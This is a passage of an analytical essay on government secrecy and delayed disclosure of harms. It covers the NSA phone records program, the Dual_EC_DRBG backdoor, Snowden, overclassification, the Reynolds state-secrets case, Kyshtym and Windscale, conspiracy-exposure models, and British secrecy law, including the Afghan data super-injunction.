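In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York agreed in the ACLU's case that Section 215 did not authorize the program. Judge Gerard Lynch called the government's interpretation of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted" (The Intercept, 2015). The court did not rule on whether the program was constitutional, and it did not order the NSA to stop (Justia, *ACLU v. Clapper*, 2015). Congress was already debating a replacement.

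The USA FREEDOM Act, which became law that June, ended the NSA's bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA needed the court's approval for each search and could follow contacts for only two steps. In the example above, the two-step limit would cut a search's reach from 421,875 numbers to 5,625. Congress also told the surveillance court to appoint outside lawyers in important new cases, unless it saw good reason not to, and required the government to publish the court's significant opinions, at least in summary. The NSA shut down the replacement system in 2019 after technical problems, and Section 215 expired in March 2020.

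A second appeals court, in California, ruled in September 2020 that the bulk collection had been illegal and might have been unconstitutional. The defendant, Basaaly Moalin, was the man who had sent money abroad in the board's one arguable success. The judges upheld his conviction because the phone records had not tainted the evidence at his trial. But after reading the classified file, they wrote that it did not support the impression officials had given of how much the records had contributed. Moalin did not learn that the program had played any part in his case until after a jury convicted him.

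Clapper came to think secrecy about the program had been a mistake. He told a reporter in 2014 that the government could have avoided the uproar by explaining the collection to the public soon after September 11.

### The suspicious random number generator

Outside experts spotted another NSA secret years before Snowden because the evidence was in a published document. Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, approved four methods of generating them. The NSA had promoted one of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, although it was far slower than the others.

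The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. At each step the generator has a secret number r. It calculates rQ and outputs most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate. It then calculates rP and uses that point's horizontal coordinate to produce the next secret number. Working backwards from rQ to r is practically impossible, so an outsider should not be able to predict the next output.

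In August 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the points P and Q could have picked a secret number e and set P = eQ. An eavesdropper who knew e could collect one output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for its missing digits to recover rQ, and multiply by e. Because e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP, this reveals the generator's next state and therefore every number that follows. The standard did not explain where P and Q had come from. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse the NSA of knowing e, since they had no way to find out.

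Their warning was public and correct, but it had little effect for six years. Many cryptographers assumed that nobody would use such a slow generator, and NIST left it in the standard. In September 2013 the *Times* reported that NSA memos from Snowden's files appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised against using the generator and withdrew it the following year. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had made the generator the default in one of its products under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

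In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, revealed that intruders had tampered with its software. Researchers found that the software used Dual_EC_DRBG and that someone had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012, which would have let them read Juniper customers' encrypted traffic. The weakness therefore endangered the companies and agencies that relied on the equipment, regardless of its value to American spies.

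### The case against Snowden

In September 2016 the House intelligence committee unanimously adopted a report that called Snowden a disgruntled employee and not a whistleblower. According to the report, he had taken 1.5 million documents, most of which concerned military and intelligence programs and had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. The committee found no evidence that he had raised his concerns with an inspector general or with Congress. He had also fled to Hong Kong and then to Russia, two places where a hostile government could try to learn what he knew.

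Barton Gellman, a journalist who received files from Snowden, pointed out errors in the committee's account of Snowden's life. The 1.5 million figure was the government's estimate of what Snowden took, probably far more than he gave to reporters. Snowden says he carried no files to Russia, and nobody has publicly proved that he did.

But Snowden also exposed spying that had no connection to Americans' rights. He told a Hong Kong newspaper about NSA hacking of computers there and in mainland China, which is the kind of work Congress funds the agency to do. Officials also said that terrorist groups changed how they communicated because of his disclosures. The committee blacked out most of its examples of damage, so readers cannot check much of this. In at least one publicly known mistake, the *Times* posted an NSA document in 2014 without properly hiding the name of an agency employee and details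 of an operation against al-Qaeda in Iraq. Snowden had handed over more than he could have read closely and relied on reporters to decide what was safe to print, whereas Ellsberg had kept back the volumes of the Pentagon Papers on peace negotiations.

The public learned about the phone records program from a single four-page court order. Publishing that order is much easier to defend than taking the other documents, because two appeals courts later found the program illegal and the board found little that it had achieved. Eric Holder, who was attorney general when prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, said in 2016 that Snowden had performed a public service by starting the debate, but had broken the law and should face trial. Snowden has said he would return to the United States if he could tell a jury why he did it, but American courts do not allow that as a defense.

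## How much is classified without need, and how long do secret harms take to surface?

Almost everyone who has reviewed the American classification system, including officials who ran it, has concluded that it keeps too much secret, but nobody has measured the excess. The delay before a secret harm becomes public is easier to measure, at least for harms that did come out, and has ranged from a few months to half a century.

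### What reviewers have found

In 1994 Congress set up the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan led. The commission reported in 1997 that federal secrets are "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret", according to Government Executive's *Panel* (1997). It found that leaks had become almost routine and that neither the public nor government employees trusted the system. It argued that the government would protect its real secrets better if it had fewer secrets overall. The commission also noted that reviewers had called the system overloaded more than forty years earlier.

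The Moynihan Commission's main proposal was a law to govern classification. Information would stay secret for only 10 years unless an agency recertified that it needed protection. After 30 years, agencies would have to release it unless they could show that disclosure would harm a person or a government activity (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Moynihan Commission calls for overhaul of secrecy system*). Congress never passed such a law. Blanton (2016) told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out (*National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*). One exception is a national declassification center, which Obama created in 2009.

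Several officials have guessed at the share of secrets that are unnecessary. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of Ronald Reagan's National Security Council, thought only 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets. When a House subcommittee pressed Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, for a figure in 2004, she said about half of secrets were unnecessary. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, thought three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. None of them had drawn and checked a sample of documents. They had also read different documents, and it is often unclear whether they meant papers that never needed protection or papers that no longer did.

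The best audit I know of would be a random sample of all secrets, re-reviewed by outsiders, and no agency has published one.

The nearest thing to a measure of needless classification dates from 2006, after historians noticed that agencies had been removing old papers from the open shelves of the US National Archives. The Information Security Oversight Office examined 1,353 of the more than 25,000 withdrawn records. It judged that 64 percent met the standards for secrecy, 24 percent clearly did not, and 12 percent were questionable. Agencies had picked these records because they looked sensitive, so the error rate for ordinary documents could be very different.

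According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), inspectors found errors in 34 percent of the 161 classified documents they read at five agencies. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the 34 percent figure is not a rate of overclassification. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 officials with authority to make original classification decisions, down from 2,362 in fiscal 2011. Some of these officials had not made a decision in more than a decade.

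The smaller number does not show that the government is making fewer secrets, because most classification is derivative. *ISOO Reports Nine Percent Drop in Classification* (Aftergood, 2006) gave a total of 14.2 million classification actions for fiscal 2005, but the 2024 figures include no such count. The spending data are also doubtful. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and ISOO could not tell whether spending had actually changed that much.

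The interagency appeals panel re-reviews documents one by one. In fiscal 2024 it decided 14 appeals for release, covering 33 documents. It released 20 in full and 6 in part. The agencies had therefore been wrong, at least in part, about 26 of the 33, but these were documents that somebody thought worth appealing over. Many were also old, including papers on Laos from 1961, and may once have deserved protection. About 1,200 appeals were waiting. At that year's pace, even counting the 44 appeals it closed without a decision, the panel would need about 20 years to clear them if nobody filed another.

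Some of the records awaiting release concern a failure to prevent an attack. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) asks for the release of a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence on al-Qaeda in presidents' daily briefings before September 11. The commission that investigated the attacks wanted its records made public, but the summary was still classified more than two decades later.

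### Why people classify too much

An employee who marks a document too low may lose their clearance and, with it, their career, but will probably face no consequences for marking it too high. Copying the highest marking from a source is also faster than working out which paragraphs are really secret. Classification guides are supposed to help, but ISOO's inspectors found defects in eight of the nine they read in fiscal 2024. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much to the reader's judgment.

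Leaning toward secrecy is sometimes sensible, since an agency can release a document later but can't take one back. But delay can also harm people, such as those living near a leaking waste tank, and the official who classifies the document doesn't bear that harm.

In fiscal 2024, only one employee challenge to a classification marking reached the appeals panel. An NSA employee brought it, and the panel sided with the agency but told it to mark more precisely which portions were secret.

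Officials who violate Obama's ban on classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment can face penalties, including dismissal. J. William Leonard, who ran ISOO under George W. Bush, tried to have these penalties applied in 2011, complaining that the NSA had improperly classified a harmless document that prosecutors then used in the case against Thomas Drake. ISOO, under a new director, rejected the complaint. Leonard said he knew of no official the government had ever punished for classifying something improperly.

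A classifier's purpose is also hard to prove. In 2004 the Army classified as Secret Major General Antonio Taguba's report on soldiers' criminal abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq. When a reporter asked why, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld answered, "You'd have to ask the classifier." The classifier could have cited the risk of retaliation against American troops as the reason.

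### The B-29 accident report

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, claiming the report contained information about the secret mission and equipment. The trial judge offered to read the report privately. When the government still refused, he ruled for the widows, and an appeals court agreed.

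The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 on March 9, 1953, in *United States v. Reynolds*, which established the state secrets privilege. The justices had not read the report either. The widows then settled for a total of $170,000, according to ABA Journal's *A State Secrets Doctrine Is Born on March 9, 1953*. Inside the Air Force (2003) reported that this was about $50,000 less than the lower courts had awarded them.

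Judith Loether was seven weeks old when her father, one of the engineers, died in the crash. She knew little about him or the lawsuit when she began reading the accident report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*. She had bought the report in 2000 from a website that sold old military crash records. The Air Force had declassified it without telling the families, in 1996 according to the ABA Journal.

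The report contained little about the mission. It showed that an engine had caught fire and that the Air Force had not fitted the heat shields that its own technical orders required to prevent such fires. The families blamed the crash on mistakes by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court will not revisit state secrets ruling*. B-29s were still flying combat missions in Korea when the Supreme Court ruled, so their crews had a practical reason to care how well the Air Force maintained the planes.

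The families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case in 2003, arguing that the Air Force had lied to it, and the Court declined. They then sued in Philadelphia, where the government denied any fraud (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2004). An appeals court ruled against them in 2005, holding that the Air Force's statements could have been a truthful claim that technical details of the B-29 were sensitive at the time.

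In *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher accuses the executive branch of misleading the courts. He may be too confident about what officials intended, but a judge who had read the report in 1950 could have seen that most of it concerned ordinary maintenance and given the widows those parts. In *Statement of Judith Loether* (2008), Loether told her story to a House subcommittee that was considering limits on the privilege, but Congress did not enact any.

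### The explosion near Kyshtym

The Soviet Union hid a much larger accident, and the CIA then kept what it knew from Americans. On September 29, 1957, less than two weeks before the Windscale reactor fire in Britain, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret plutonium plant in the Ural Mountains. The tank's cooling system had failed, so the liquid inside evaporated and the remaining dry salts heated up until they exploded. The cloud contaminated a strip of land about 300 kilometers long, and over the next two years the authorities moved roughly 10,000 people out of their homes. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the plant's own town did not appear on maps.

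Vague reports of a Soviet nuclear accident reached Western newspapers in 1958. By about 1959 the CIA had reports from informants but did not publish them. In November 1976 Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned the explosion in the British magazine *New Scientist*, assuming that Western experts already knew about it. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story "rubbish". A year later, campaigners linked to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain CIA files that supported Medvedev's account. The Soviet government admitted the accident only in 1989.

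Antinuclear campaigners accused the CIA of protecting the American nuclear industry. It may have been, but it also had informants to protect, and much of their information was secondhand. The agency could have announced that a Soviet waste tank had probably exploded without revealing who had described it. People near Hanford would have had good reason to care, because the plant also stored plutonium waste in tanks. In 1990, a year after the Soviet admission, Congress passed a provision sponsored by Representative Ron Wyden that ordered the Energy Department to identify Hanford tanks at risk of a dangerous rise in temperature or pressure.

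### From six months to half a century

The table below shows how long the harms in these cases and others took to surface. Two surfaced quickly. At Abu Ghraib, soldiers photographed the abuse, and a military policeman, Joseph Darby, gave the pictures to Army investigators in January 2004. CBS broadcast some of them in April. In the My Lai massacre of 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Ronald Ridenhour, a veteran who had heard about it from men who were there, wrote to Congress and the Pentagon, and the reporter Seymour Hersh published the story in 1969.

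| Harm | When it happened | When insiders knew | When the public learned | Who revealed it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee syphilis study (never classified) | 1932–72 | By 1947, when penicillin was available | 1972 | Peter Buxtun, through the Associated Press | 25 years |
| Radioactive iodine from Hanford's routine work | From 1944 | By 1946 | 1986 | Energy Department, after activists' requests | 40 years |
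| Plutonium injections | 1945–47 | 1945 | 1993 | Eileen Welsome | 48 years |
| B-29 crash | 1948 | 1948–49 | 2000 | Judith Loether | About 51 years |
| Green Run | 1949 | 1949 | 1986 | Energy Department, after activists' requests | 36 years |
| FBI disruption of political groups (COINTELPRO) | 1956–71 | 1956 | 1971 | Burglars who took FBI files | 15 years |
| Kyshtym explosion | 1957 | CIA by about 1959 | 1976 | Zhores Medvedev | About 17 years |
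| Misleading statements about Vietnam | 1964–65 | 1964–65 | 1971 | Daniel Ellsberg | 6–7 years |
| My Lai massacre | 1968 | 1968 | 1969 | Ronald Ridenhour and Seymour Hersh | 20 months |
| NSA bulk phone records | 2001–15 | 2001 | 2006 in part, 2013 with proof | *USA Today*, then Edward Snowden | Under 5 or almost 12 years |
| Abuse at Abu Ghraib | 2003 | 2003 | 2004 | Joseph Darby's photographs, through CBS | About 6 months |

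Some of these dates depend on judgment. The lag for the plutonium injections would fall to 26 years if measured to 1971, when the main report was declassified. The means of exposure also varied. COINTELPRO became public because activists broke into an FBI office and gave the files to the press, as *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* recounts.

The Tuskegee study is a useful comparison because it was never classified. From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama. It told them they were being treated for "bad blood" and kept them from effective treatment even after penicillin became standard. Its doctors published their results in medical journals from 1936, but, as with the Fernald experiments, this did not bring the harm to public attention. Buxtun, who worked for the service in San Francisco, objected in 1966 and again in 1968.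 An expert panel reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue, so Buxtun took the story to a reporter.

The table cannot show how long a typical secret lasts, because it leaves out every harm that nobody has exposed. This is partly why the recent cases look quicker. If officials hid a harm in 2005 that will take 40 years to surface, no such table will include it until 2045. Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that the same problem applies to conspiracies in general, because nobody can give an example of one that is still secret, however many there are.

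### Estimating the chance of exposure

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) tried to calculate how long a secret can last. He wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would have collapsed quickly. His model assumes that each insider has the same small chance, p, of exposing the secret in a given year, that insiders act independently, and that one disclosure is enough to end the secret.

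If each of N insiders has a tiny chance p of exposing a secret in a given year, the chance that all of them keep quiet that year is (1 − p)^N, or about exp(−pN). Over t years, the chance of exposure is about 1 − exp(−pNt), so doubling the number of insiders has the same effect as doubling the number of years. Grimes's formula differs slightly because he treats the yearly chance of exposure as a rate, but the results are nearly the same unless a program is very large.

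To estimate p, the chance that any one insider exposes a secret in a given year, Grimes used the NSA's PRISM program, which collected internet communications, the Tuskegee study, and faulty forensic work at the FBI's laboratory. He assumed that each secret had reached a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA employees as insiders over six years, which gives about 4 disclosures per million insiders per year. The Tuskegee figure was almost the same, but the FBI figure was about 60 times higher.

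Suppose 100 people share a secret for 20 years. With the PRISM estimate, pNt is about 0.008, so the chance of exposure is less than 1 percent. With 10,000 people, pNt is about 0.82 and the chance rises to 56 percent. The FBI estimate gives 39 percent for 100 people and near certainty for 10,000. The result for a small program therefore depends almost entirely on which scandal is used to estimate p.

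Grimes's paper also contained a mathematical error. When the number of insiders changed over time, he multiplied the current yearly rate by the total number of years instead of adding up the rates year by year. In one example, with 5,000 conspirators who gradually died, the chance of exposure peaked at 38 percent after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Readers raised the problem within a week. One comment in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) asked whether much of substance would remain once the error was removed. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with an integral, which adds up the changing rates. His results for a constant number of insiders, like the calculations above, did not change.

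The estimates of p are a more serious weakness because they come from exposed cases. Suppose ten programs each have 1,000 insiders over 20 years, and only one program is exposed. An analyst who knows only about that one, and assumes as Grimes did that its chance of exposure was 50 percent, will estimate p at about 35 per million. The true figure, with one exposure in ten, is about 5 per million. Grimes acknowledged that using exposed cases might inflate p, but thought he had more than offset this by counting whole staffs as insiders, which lowered the estimate.

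Hagen objects that the formula shouldn't count a whole staff, because compartments keep most employees from knowing the secret. The formula would give a 77 percent chance of exposure if 120,000 people had known the Manhattan Project's purpose for three years, but only about 2 percent if 2,000 had. Hagen also doubts that one disclosure is always enough to expose a secret. *USA Today*'s 2006 story left readers unsure about the NSA's phone database, and doctors in the Tuskegee syphilis study had been publishing their results for 36 years before the public noticed.

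The probability that an insider reveals the secret, p, also varies from person to person. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the idea that people are more likely to reveal a secret when they have much to gain and little to lose. Insiders who expose a classified program risk prison and the loss of their clearances. Many may also see nothing to expose, because they believe the program protects the country and lawyers have approved it.

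### Leaks that officials tolerate

Officials nevertheless leak often. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) cites a Senate committee that counted 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers in the first half of 1986. In a survey from the same decade, 42 percent of current and former senior officials said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak to the press, although the question was not limited to classified information. Yet in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act, the government prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaks to the media.

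David Pozen, a law professor, argues that senior officials tolerate leaks because they benefit from them. They give reporters secrets to promote a policy, test public reaction or answer a rival. If the government punished every unauthorized leak, readers would realize that the unpunished leaks were official messages and find them less persuasive. Leaks also let some overclassified information reach the public without reform of the classification system. Pozen does not think the difficulty of catching leakers is the main reason leaks go unpunished. Between 2005 and 2009 the FBI identified suspects in 14 of the 26 leaks it investigated, and agencies often did not ask for an investigation at all.

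Pozen's account helps explain why a government that leaks so much can still keep a hazard secret for decades. Most leaks come from senior officials, who know reporters and have something to gain. Mid-level employees rarely have those contacts and have much more to lose. An engineer who discovers that a missile might catch fire in storage is much less likely to talk to a reporter than a cabinet secretary seeking funding for a new missile. Some of the evidence is old, however, and leak prosecutions became more common under Obama.

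## Do the UK and other democracies protect warnings better?

Formally, several democracies treat people who reveal secrets more leniently than the United States does. Canada has a public-interest defence in its secrecy law, Germany has stopped prosecuting reporters as accomplices of their sources, and the European Court of Human Rights has ruled in favour of a Romanian intelligence employee who went to the press. The UK has shorter prison sentences for leaks than the US, but its judges can forbid publication in advance. Between 2023 and 2025, one such order kept a serious government mistake from the public and almost all of Parliament.

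### How British law developed

Until 1989, it was a crime for UK officials to pass on almost any government information without permission. The law, section 2 of the Official Secrets Act 1911, made an exception for telling someone whom the official had a duty to inform "in the interest of the State". Clive Ponting, a civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, relied on that exception. In 1984 he sent a member of Parliament documents showing that ministers had misled Parliament about the *General Belgrano*, an Argentine cruiser that a British submarine sank in the Falklands War, killing 323 people. The MP passed them to the chairman of a parliamentary committee, who returned them to the ministry.

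At Ponting's trial, the judge told the jury that the interests of the state were whatever the government of the day said they were. The jury acquitted him anyway in February 1985.

The government next failed to suppress *Spycatcher*, the memoir of Peter Wright, a retired officer of the domestic intelligence service MI5. In 1986 English judges barred two newspapers from reporting Wright's allegations, and kept the ban in place after the book went on sale in the United States in July 1987, even though any traveler could then bring home a copy. Britain's highest court lifted the ban in October 1988. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that it had been acceptable only until the American edition appeared.

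Parliament replaced section 2 with the Official Secrets Act 1989, which covers far less information but leaves out the exception that Ponting had used. Intelligence officers commit a crime if they reveal anything about their work, harmful or not. For other officials and for contractors, prosecutors must show that a disclosure about defense, intelligence or foreign relations was damaging or likely to be. A reporter who publishes a leak on these subjects is guilty only if the leak is damaging and the reporter had reason to know that. The attorney general must approve most prosecutions, and the maximum sentence is two years, compared with ten years per count under the US Espionage Act.

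Defendants can argue that they had no reason to think the disclosure would do damage, but not that the public needed to know. Officials also cannot lawfully take a secret to an ordinary member of Parliament on their own initiative, as Ponting did. If the engineer with the unstable missile propellant worked for a British contractor, she could argue to a jury that news of a fire risk would not weaken the army, but not that she spoke out because the towns near the depots were in danger.

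David Shayler, a former MI5 officer who gave documents to a newspaper in 1997, tested whether this was compatible with the right to free expression. In 2002 the Law Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that it was, because Shayler could have taken his concerns to the police, to ministers or to a counselor for intelligence staff. He could also have asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison.

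Katharine Gun's leak is one of the few in this history that came before the decision it concerned. Gun was a translator at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. In early 2003 she leaked an NSA request for help in spying on the United Nations delegations whose votes could authorize an invasion of Iraq. The *Observer* printed it on March 2, less than three weeks before the war began. Prosecutors charged her but dropped the case in February 2004, after her lawyers asked for the government's legal advice on the war. The leak embarrassed both governments but did not stop the invasion.

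Britain also relies on voluntary restraint. A committee of officials and editors issues standing DSMA notices, which ask the media to seek advice before publishing details of military operations, weapons, intelligence methods and similar subjects. Editors may ignore the notices, but the government can still go to court. In 2005 it threatened the editor of the *Daily Mirror* with prosecution and an injunction over a leaked memo, and the editor said the paper had "essentially agreed to comply", according to a legal textbook chapter from Oxford University Press. In July 2013, after officials threatened legal action over the Snowden files, *Guardian* staff destroyed the computers holding them while GCHQ technicians watched. The paper continued its reporting from New York, where a judge was very unlikely to block publication.

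### The defence that Parliament has not added

In 2015 the government asked the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, to review these laws. The Commission's provisional plan of 2017 included no public-interest defence, which the Campaign for Freedom of Information and Article 19 criticised in a joint response. In September 2020 the Commission instead recommended such a defence for anyone charged under the 1989 Act, including journalists, and an independent commissioner to investigate concerns about wrongdoing (Law Commission, 2020).

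Other parts of the package would have made convictions easier. The Commission wanted to remove the requirement that prosecutors prove a public servant's leak did damage, according to Scottish Legal News' *Recommended spy laws include full defence to unauthorised disclosure*. It also asked Parliament to consider longer sentences for the most serious leaks.

The legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg reported that the government firmly rejected the defence, even though the Commission could not be sure that the 1989 Act respected the right to free expression. In *Journalistic freedoms*, a factsheet on what became the National Security Act 2023, the government said the 1989 Act was too complex to reform in the same bill. It also argued that a spy could pose as a whistleblower, and that disproving the claim might require evidence too sensitive to use in court. That difficulty is real, but the government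 raised it about espionage, and the Commission had proposed the defence for leaks. As of July 2026, the 1989 Act still had no such defence.

The 2023 Act replaced the old espionage laws. It allows a life sentence for disclosing protected information, but only if the conduct is linked to a foreign power and the person knows, or ought to know, that their purpose is prejudicial to the UK's "safety or interests". The government maintains that genuine whistleblowers and journalists would not meet these conditions.

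Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who reviews the Act for Parliament, is less sure. In *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation*, Hall (2025) notes that intending to benefit a foreign power is enough to establish a link to it, even without any contact. Foreign funding for the work can also create the link. Since a 1960s case about protesters at an air base, courts have let ministers define the country's interests, much as Ponting's judge did. Hall notes that exposing embarrassing secrets rarely suits a government and could wreck trade negotiations. He expects prosecutors to use their discretion sensibly, but calls this "limited comfort" to someone worried about breaking the law.

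### The fire at Windscale

On October 10, 1957, workers at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, found that a reactor making plutonium for British bombs was on fire. They put it out the next day. The estimate at the time was that the fire had released about 20,000 curies of radioactive iodine. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*, a 2024 study, gives a figure of nearly 50,000 curies, about six times as much as the Green Run released at Hanford in 1949.

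Unlike Hanford's neighbors, people near Windscale got a warning. Batten (2011), in *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation*, writes that the plant's health staff found up to 0.8 microcuries of iodine per liter in local milk. No official limit existed, so they agreed on one of 0.1 to protect children and pregnant women. On the evening of October 12 the police and the milk board began waking farmers to tell them not to sell their milk. The ban grew to cover 200 square miles and about 600 farms. Officials explained so little at first that rumors spread of cattle being slaughtered, and they held no public meetings until October 16. But the ban probably prevented most of the harm. *Airborne Radioiodine*, a 2026 review, reports that studies up to 2020 found no statistically significant rise in thyroid cancer among the people most exposed.

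The government was much less open about why the reactor had caught fire. A committee under the physicist William Penney interviewed 37 people in nine days and reported on October 26. It found that operators had reheated the reactor too soon and too fast during routine maintenance, and it strongly criticized the plant's equipment and organization. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the House of Commons on November 8 that he wanted to give the country "the fullest possible information", according to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament. But he published a White Paper containing a "less technical version" of Penney's report instead of the report itself.

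The full report became public in January 1988, under a rule that opened government papers after thirty years. Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988) summarizes a New Year's Day radio broadcast, which revealed that Macmillan had ordered the rewriting after warnings that the original would damage public confidence in nuclear power. He also hoped to persuade the US Congress to share nuclear weapons secrets with Britain, and feared the original would make this harder.

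It is unclear how much the public lost. Energy Secretary Cecil Parkinson told MPs that the papers released in 1988 contained nothing new about the causes or effects of the fire (Hansard, 1988). The government had published four White Papers within a year of the fire and some 70 reports in all. But for thirty years, nobody outside the government could check the summary against the original. When an MP asked in 1957 for an independent committee of scientists, Macmillan replied that all the real experts worked, in one way or another, for the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale. The experts' ties to the Authority were a good reason to let foreign and university scientists read Penney's report.

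The fire also released polonium, which Britain was making for its bombs. In 1986 the Christian Science Monitor's *Recklessness and deceit in Britain's nuclear industry* called this a 26-year secret, kept because mentioning polonium would have revealed how the bomb worked. But a minister listed two scientific papers from 1958 that had mentioned it, one in *Nature* (Hansard, 1988). As with the American experiments on schoolchildren, specialists could read about the polonium decades before the public noticed. In 1983 scientists added it to their estimates of the fire's effects and calculated that the fallout might eventually cause 33 cancer deaths. In 1988 the government estimated about 100.

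An earlier leak at Windscale may have been a worse failure of warning. In 1989 Lord Hatch told the House of Lords that Macmillan's papers described contamination of more than 800 farms before the fire, and that people had kept drinking the milk without being told (Hansard, 1989).

Some British nuclear records have taken even longer to become public. In March 2026 the *Mirror* revealed a secret review of fallout from the hydrogen bomb tests of 1957–58 near Kiritimati, in the Pacific. The review contains new evidence of radioactive contamination in fish there, according to Beyond Nuclear International's *Fatal fallout* (2026). Military History Matters' *New evidence comes to light for Britain’s nuclear test veterans* (2026) reports that staff at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment compiled the review in 2014. Meanwhile, veterans of the tests were seeking compensation without success.

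### The list of Afghan applicants

In early 2022 someone working for the British government accidentally sent out a spreadsheet about Afghans who had applied to move to the UK after the Taliban took power. Many had worked with British forces. The spreadsheet held 33,000 records on almost 19,000 applicants, according to ICLR's *Comments on the MOD Afghan data leak superinjunction case*. The Ministry of Defence learned of the leak in August 2023, when part of the list appeared on Facebook.

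The ministry asked for an order against reporting the leak. On September 1, Mr Justice Robin Knowles went further than it had requested and issued a super-injunction, which prohibits people from revealing even that the order exists, and applied it to everyone in the world. The High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025) gives the history. Several news organizations knew about the leak and contested the order in private hearings. The judge excluded them and their lawyers when the most sensitive evidence was heard, and let security-cleared advocates represent their interests.

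The ministry had a strong argument. The Taliban might not know about the list, and publicity could send them looking for it. If they got it, they could kill or injure thousands of people whom Britain had no realistic way to protect. The public could still learn of the blunder later, after the danger of irreversible harm had been weighed. Mr Justice Chamberlain, who took over the case, accepted this argument in November 2023, largely to give the government time to make a plan. But he warned that the order had created a "scrutiny vacuum" by shutting down the ordinary ways of holding a government to account.

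Parliament did not know that the list had leaked, that a court had banned any mention of it, or that ministers had created a secret route to bring the people most at risk to Britain. By May 2024 the government planned to offer relocation to about 20,000 people, including relatives, at a cost Chamberlain put at "several billion pounds". Ministers briefed a few senior figures, including the opposition's defense spokesman, John Healey, but not the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members routinely handle secrets. MPs can say what they like in Parliament without being prosecuted, so any who found out could have revealed the leak there. In July 2024 voters elected a new government without knowing about any of this.

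Most of the Afghans on the list did not know either. After hearing a ministry witness questioned that May, Chamberlain concluded that the order was probably protecting the people due for relocation, though there was a significant chance it was endangering some of them. He thought the order was probably doing more harm than good to the larger group whom Britain did not plan to move. Someone who does not know that their name has leaked has no reason to change address or leave the country. Chamberlain ordered an end to the secrecy, but the Court of Appeal overruled him in July.

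The new government, with Healey as defense secretary, kept the order for another year. It also asked Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant who had no part in the earlier decisions, to review the policy. Rimmer reported in June 2025 that the Taliban already had so much other data that the list was "unlikely to substantially change an individual's existing exposure", and that they were unlikely to target people merely for being on it. *'Serious departmental error'* (Markson, 2025) reports that Chamberlain lifted the order on July 15, 2025, and that Healey announced the end of the secret route.

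Rimmer's findings do not prove that the judges were wrong in 2023, when less time had passed since the Taliban takeover and nobody had studied the question as closely. But the courts had relied for almost two years on the ministry's own assessment of a danger it had caused. Chamberlain wrote that others should consider whether judges give such assessments too much weight. The ministry could have commissioned an outside review in the first few months without telling the public anything.

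### Australia, Canada and Germany

Australia prosecuted an intelligence officer who had first complained through the official channel. In 2004 its foreign intelligence service bugged the government offices of East Timor, a poor neighbor, while the two countries were negotiating over undersea oil and gas. The officer, known publicly only as Witness K, complained to the inspector-general of the intelligence agencies and received permission to consult a lawyer, Bernard Collaery. East Timor later used the bugging to challenge the resulting treaty. In 2018 prosecutors charged both men with revealing secrets. Witness K pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence. A new attorney general dropped the case against Collaery in 2022, after four years of partly secret hearings.

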